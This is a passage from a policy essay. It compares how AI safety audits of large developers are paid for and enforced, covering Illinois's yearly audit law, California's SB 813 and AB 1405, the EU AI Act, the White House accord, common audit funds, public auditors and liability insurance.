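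### A yearly audit in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each company must write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and must hire an outside auditor once a year to check whether it has complied.

The developer chooses the auditor and pays it. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. These rules stop a developer from paying extra for a clean report, but not from replacing the auditor the following year, so the dependence cost, B, remains. Illinois does not license auditors, and the Act's penalties apply only to developers, though an auditor that misses a danger may lose its reputation or face a claim under other law.

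Illinois's yearly audit schedule solves part of the commitment problem, because nobody can cancel the audit after a run of good results. It also partly makes up for small fines. A first violation costs the developer at most $1 million and later ones at most $3 million each, and only the state's attorney general can sue. In the running example (invented figures, in millions of dollars), the firm gains 2 by skipping its safety measures. If the fine is 1, a yearly audit deters the firm only if it catches more than two-thirds of violations. If the fine were 18, catching a tenth would be enough. With such small fines, the law depends on thorough audits, but it gives auditors little incentive to do them.

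The audit also tests only whether the developer has kept to its own plan, so a developer with an undemanding plan can pass easily. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the premises without taking notes. The developer then publishes a redacted report and sends the state a redacted copy.

The Act gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" but does not mention interviews. It protects employees who report dangers to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it does not name the auditor as one of these recipients. After the dismissals at OpenAI, some employees may hesitate to say much to an auditor.

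The state agency's funding is better designed. Each large developer must pay its share of the cost of administering the law, including any shortfall from earlier years. Because this levy is compulsory, the agency's B is close to zero. Illinois could have paid the auditors the same way.

The bill met little resistance. It passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0, as LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records.

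### What California passed

The legislative record shows that California's main bill on the subject, SB 813, passed. The Senate approved the final text 37–0 on 30 August 2026 and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the law and its history. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* (2026) also lists it as chapter 179 of that year's statutes. However, AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay republished by the Institute for Law & AI, reports that the bill failed.

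Legislators removed the liability protection described in the essay. An early version of the bill, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model later hurt someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. Under the signed law, a court may consider an audit as evidence, but the audit does not decide the case.

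In most proposals, an independent verification organization (IVO) is a private body that government licenses to certify developers against safety outcomes. California's law keeps the term but uses it for an auditor whose expertise the state has recognised. The Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for this status by January 2028, along with procedures for withdrawing it over conflicts of interest, false statements or poor work. An IVO may charge the developer market rates, provided the fee does not depend on the findings. No developer has to hire one, and *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the framework voluntary.

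A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 2029, anyone who sells audits of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law must first register with the same agency. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the text. Auditors may not review their own work or audit a client if another business relationship would probably impair their independence. They must describe what they could not examine, which would make a short deadline or a refused request visible to the client, but the law does not require them to publish the report. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register.

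AB 1405 also bars auditors from negotiating for a job with a company while they are auditing it. The ban would have covered the job talks that Bak-Coleman found disclosed in METR's report, had the law applied to that assessment. But auditors can start talks as soon as the audit ends, because the legislature dropped a 12-month wait that was in an earlier version of the bill. An auditor who hopes for a job at the company therefore still has a reason to please it during the audit.

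Registration may reduce the number of auditors. The agency estimated that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). Registration fees cannot exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If fees covered the full estimate and 50 auditors registered, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford this more easily than a small nonprofit. Licensed accountants also have an easier route, because the law accepts their own professional standards in place of its independence rules.

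### Connecticut, Congress, Europe and the White House

Connecticut has gone further towards the original idea of IVOs. A law passed in spring 2026 lets its consumer-protection department approve up to five IVOs in a multi-year pilot. According to AI Frontiers, their certificates would help a company in court but not shield it completely. In Congress, members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. If it became law, Illinois could accept compliance with the act in place of the state's own rules, but only if the federal audits were at least roughly as strict.

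The European Union relies more on public authorities. Its AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and requires the developer to provide access. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these models' developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum would be $300 million, or 300 times the Illinois fine for a first violation.

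Most day-to-day evaluation in Europe still depends on the developer. Koivula and Tlaie note that a voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, sets out when they need an independent assessment. The developer finds the evaluator, but may go without one if its model is similar to another that is known to be safe, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The Commission's own power to inspect would deter developers more if the Commission committed to using it regularly.

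The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is the weakest of these arrangements. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. President Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, but nobody can enforce it in court. A company could respond to an unwelcome audit by changing its auditor or leaving the accord.

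| Law or plan | What it asks of developers | Who chooses and pays the auditor | Who licenses or disciplines the auditor | What an auditor loses under it for missing a danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | a yearly audit from 2028 | the developer | nobody | nothing |
| California SB 813 | nothing, since audits are optional | the developer | a state agency | possibly its IVO status |
| California AB 1405 | nothing, since it regulates auditors | the client | a state agency or the accountancy board | its registration, if it broke the rules |
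| Connecticut's pilot | no audit, but certificates help in court | typically the developer | the consumer-protection department | presumably its approval |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | audits by a licensed IVO | typically the developer | the federal government | presumably its licence |
| EU rules | external evaluation in some cases, for those who follow the code | the developer, or the Commission for its own evaluations | no licence | nothing specified |
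| White House accord | an external auditor, voluntarily | presumably the developer | nobody | nothing |

No arrangement in the table makes an auditor pay for the harm that follows a danger it missed. The most an auditor can lose is usually its licence. Suppose the licence is worth 50 in future profits and the auditor has an even chance of losing it after an accident. Its expected loss from an accident, L, is then 25, which is a tenth of the loss needed to make it inspect even a firm that was certainly violating.

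### The case for licensed private verifiers

Supporters of private oversight respond to this criticism that a public regulator might do worse. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the safety outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators, and developers must buy oversight from one of them. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, favours a version he calls "private governance". The nonprofit Fathom turned Ball's idea into model legislation, and California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of the California bill.

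The argument for private verifiers is that legislators and agencies understand advanced AI less well than the companies that build it, and any rules they write may be out of date by the time they take effect. Private verifiers work closer to the technology and can change a test in weeks, pay salaries that attract scarce experts and compete to find better methods. In the model's terms, they have a lower monitoring cost, c, and a higher detection probability, d.

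Competition on methods could benefit firms and verifiers without leaving the public worse off. In the running example, the law requires safety measures that cost 6. If a verifier finds another way to make the firm equally safe for 4, the firm saves 2 and the verifier wins a client. A rulebook that listed the approved measures would have prevented this.

But a lenient verifier can offer the firm the same saving. If it certifies the firm without requiring any measures, the firm saves 6 and expects to pay 4 more in liability, so it also gains 2 and has no financial reason to prefer the inventive verifier. Protection from lawsuits would make the lenient verifier more attractive. If a certificate halved victims' chance of compensation, skipping the measures would add only 2 to the firm's expected liability, and the firm would gain 4. The presumption of reasonable care, which California's legislators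 dropped from SB 813, was therefore the most dangerous part of the bill.

Hadfield's answer is for the government to hold the private regulators accountable for safety outcomes. This works where outcomes are frequent enough to measure, so a verifier of lorry brakes would soon build up a record. But suppose a verifier has three AI developers as clients, and skipping safety measures raises each one's yearly accident risk from 0.5 to 2.5 per cent. After five years, a verifier whose clients had all skipped the measures would still have a 68 per cent chance of having no accidents on its record, compared with 93 per cent for one whose clients had all taken them. The government would therefore have to judge verifiers by their methods, which requires some of the expertise it supposedly lacks.

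It may not need as much, however, because repeating a sample of a verifier's tests is easier than inventing them. Repeating tests is unusually practical for AI, because a developer can save an exact copy of a model for a second evaluator to examine, whereas a factory's emissions change from day to day. A licensing agency with a small laboratory and a legal right to those copies could make useful back-checks. None of the American laws passed so far gives an agency such a laboratory.

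Ball compares his scheme to bank supervision, but that precedent is less reassuring than it might seem. Bank examiners are public employees whom the bank does not hire. Even so, state supervisors, who depend on banks' fees, were more lenient than federal ones, although nobody has shown that the fees were the reason.

AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically select and pay the organizations that certify them. Evidence from Gujarat's pollution auditors and bond ratings suggests this is a serious flaw. But a government could license private verifiers and still decide which one examined which developer, so the objection applies more to the bills as written than to private verification.

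### Three other ways to arrange the money

The main alternatives change different parts of the monitor's calculation, so one may fix a weakness that another leaves in place.

| Arrangement | Monitoring cost, c | Dependence cost, B | Accident loss, L |
|---|---|---|---|
| developer hires a licensed verifier | the fee covers it, and expertise keeps it low | next year's contract | reputation and licence |
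| levy pays an assigned auditor | a flat fee covers it, but each new auditor has to learn the developer's systems | near zero if the levy is compulsory | no higher without back-checks |
| public auditor | the budget limits it, but access to secret information can lower it | no contract to lose, but political pressure and hopes of a job | whatever officials feel or risk in their careers |
| insurer | premiums cover it | the client's future premiums | claims, up to the limit of the policy |

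### A common fund for auditors

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company would contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At 2025 spending levels, that would be roughly $10 million to $50 million for each leading company, about what a large listed company pays its financial auditor.

The budget would grow with the industry. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta plan about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. If all of it went on AI development, 0.05 per cent would be about $360 million, several times what donors committed to METR over six months.

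Whoever controls the fund controls the choice of auditor. Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, set up the fund and provide its first money. An independent nonprofit would then run it, with advice from industry and civil society. Having a nonprofit run the fund would also ease the concern that competitors might break antitrust law by pooling money. The nonprofit would set minimum qualifications for assessors, rotate them between companies after a set period and give them a protected way to report interference.

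Because contributions would be voluntary, the dependence cost could move from the auditor to the fund. Suppose a company pays 50 a year, and a harsh report raises the chance that it leaves by 10 percentage points. Over four years the fund would expect to lose 20, which equals the report's value to the public in the running example. The fund could favour assessors who caused less trouble, without anyone telling them to be gentle. A compulsory levy removes the threat of companies leaving the fund, and Illinois already has a legal mechanism for one.

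Industry representatives could still influence the fund through its rules. Defining approved methods narrowly or setting a short standard deadline would lower d for every audit. This influence would be easier to see if companies held no majority on the board and the board published its reasons for each assignment.

Assigning auditors also requires having enough of them. Apollo's review of OpenAI calls for six people for four months, or two person-years. Reviews of that size at all six companies that signed the White House accord would take 12 person-years. Existing organizations could probably manage that for one subject, but a full audit would cover many, including biology, cybersecurity and the developer's internal controls.

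Conflicts of interest shrink the pool further. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, and Accenture promotes Anthropic's tools, so both would have a conflict in auditing Anthropic. If only two or three auditors remain for a given subject, a developer can guess which one it will get and stay on good terms with all of them. A levy could pay to train more auditors, but only if the funding were committed for several years, because few experts will leave a well-paid job at a developer for a single year's funding.

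Paying auditors from a pool mostly removes B but does not make them inspect thoroughly, so a fund for AI auditors would also need something like the back-checks and accuracy bonuses used in Gujarat.

### Public auditors for the most sensitive tests

Some tests suit public auditors better than any contractor. An evaluator testing whether a model could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon needs to know what real help would look like. Much of that knowledge is secret, and a good set of test questions could itself be dangerous. Governments already employ people with the necessary clearance, so their monitoring cost c for these tests may be lower than a private firm's. Developers may also be more willing to show their security weaknesses to a government laboratory than to a consultant who works for their rivals.

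Public auditors do not rely on developers for contracts, but the British and American institutes still need developers' consent to test unreleased models. A legal right of access like the European Commission's would remove the need for consent and let the auditors set their own timetable instead of accepting a few days before a release.

Political pressure would remain. A government that sees AI as a race with a rival country may not want to hear that its leading company should slow down, and the near miss at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant showed that officials can give too much weight to an owner's costs even when they expect no reward. A public institute that cannot match the developers' salaries will also lose experienced staff to them, which raises both c and B.

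These weaknesses are a reason to give public auditors a limited task. They could run the few tests that need secret information and recheck a sample of the tests done by private auditors. A fixed schedule written into law would help them resist cuts after several years without an accident.

### Insurance and the insurer's capital

AI Frontiers prefers mandatory liability insurance as the remedy, because the insurer would risk its own money on its judgement of the developer. If it wrongly approved a dangerous firm, it would have to pay the claims, while an auditor might face no consequences for the same mistake.

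After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865 and killed one person, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first TÜV, one of the German inspection bodies that now test cars and medical devices. Koivula and Tlaie recount this history and suggest that insurers could likewise offer AI developers lower premiums for undergoing credible assessments.

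The premium gives the developer a reason to be safe every year, and not only after an accident. Suppose the law forbids the firm in the running example to operate without insurance. The safety measures lower the accident risk by 2 percentage points, so an insurer that knows the firm has taken them can reduce the premium by

0.02 × (chance that victims sue) × (amount the policy pays).

The measures cost 6 and the inspection that confirms them costs 4, so the firm gains from having both only if the discount exceeds 10. The table assumes that inspections catch every violation and that victims can collect only from the policy.

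| Harm from an accident | Limit of the policy | Victims who sue | Discount for being safe | Gain to the firm | Gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | half | 4 | −6 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | half | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | all | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | all | 20 | 10 | 190 |

With a limit of 400, insurance changes nothing, because the policy pays no more than the firm's own assets would have. A higher limit solves the problem of firms too poor to pay for the harm they cause, but it does not help victims who cannot show what hurt them. In the second row, therefore, the firm has no reason to choose safety even though the policy covers the whole harm. Insurance works only as well as the liability law behind it, which is why Koivula and Tlaie want clear rules about who is responsible for harm from AI.

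In the last row, which shows the effect of a catastrophe, the firm buys these measures, but an accident risk of 0.5 per cent remains. It would refuse further measures that cost 10 and lowered the risk to 0.1 per cent. They would prevent another 40 of expected harm but reduce the premium by only 4, because neither the firm nor the insurer bears any loss above 1,000. Raising the legal limit helps only as far as insurers can pay. Illinois counts an AI risk as catastrophic if it involves at least $1 billion of damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and the damage from the worst accidents people fear would exceed any insurer's assets.

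Insurers usually cope with large losses by spreading them over many clients who are unlikely to suffer them at the same time, such as breweries whose boilers fail independently. But only a handful of companies lead AI development, and they use similar methods, so a flaw in one model may well exist in the others. A single model can also fail in thousands of businesses on the same day. Insurers might therefore exclude the largest risks from their policies, and a law that allowed this would remove cover where it was most needed.

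Competition for clients can also weaken inspections. In the third row of the table, a careful insurer has to charge a safe firm at least 9, which covers 5 in expected claims and 4 for the inspection. A rival with assets of only 50 could skip the inspection and charge 8. Even if the firm were unsafe, with a yearly accident risk of 2.5 per cent, the rival would expect to lose only 0.025 × 50 = 1.25 a year, because an accident would bankrupt it. It would therefore profit even from the most dangerous clients. To prevent this, a regulator would have to make insurers hold enough capital. Insurance regulators already do this in other industries, so it is a more familiar task than judging the safety of an AI model.

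An insurer also has a B, since a developer that dislikes a strict inspection can move its policy to another insurer, and losing one of five or six possible clients would hurt. But unlike a client-paid auditor, an insurer that gave in would have to cover the bad risk itself. If victims always sued, each unsafe client would add 20 a year to the insurer's expected claims, so leniency would be profitable only if the client brought in more than that. Insurers could also hire today's evaluators, who would then want to please a customer that loses money when the report is wrong.

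American nuclear law requires each plant to carry about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident causes more damage than that, the operators of all the other reactors must also contribute, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Operators are not liable for damage above that total, and Congress decides who pays for it. Because they share the cost of accidents, operators have a financial reason to worry about each other's safety. AI developers in a similar pool might press for honest audits of their rivals.
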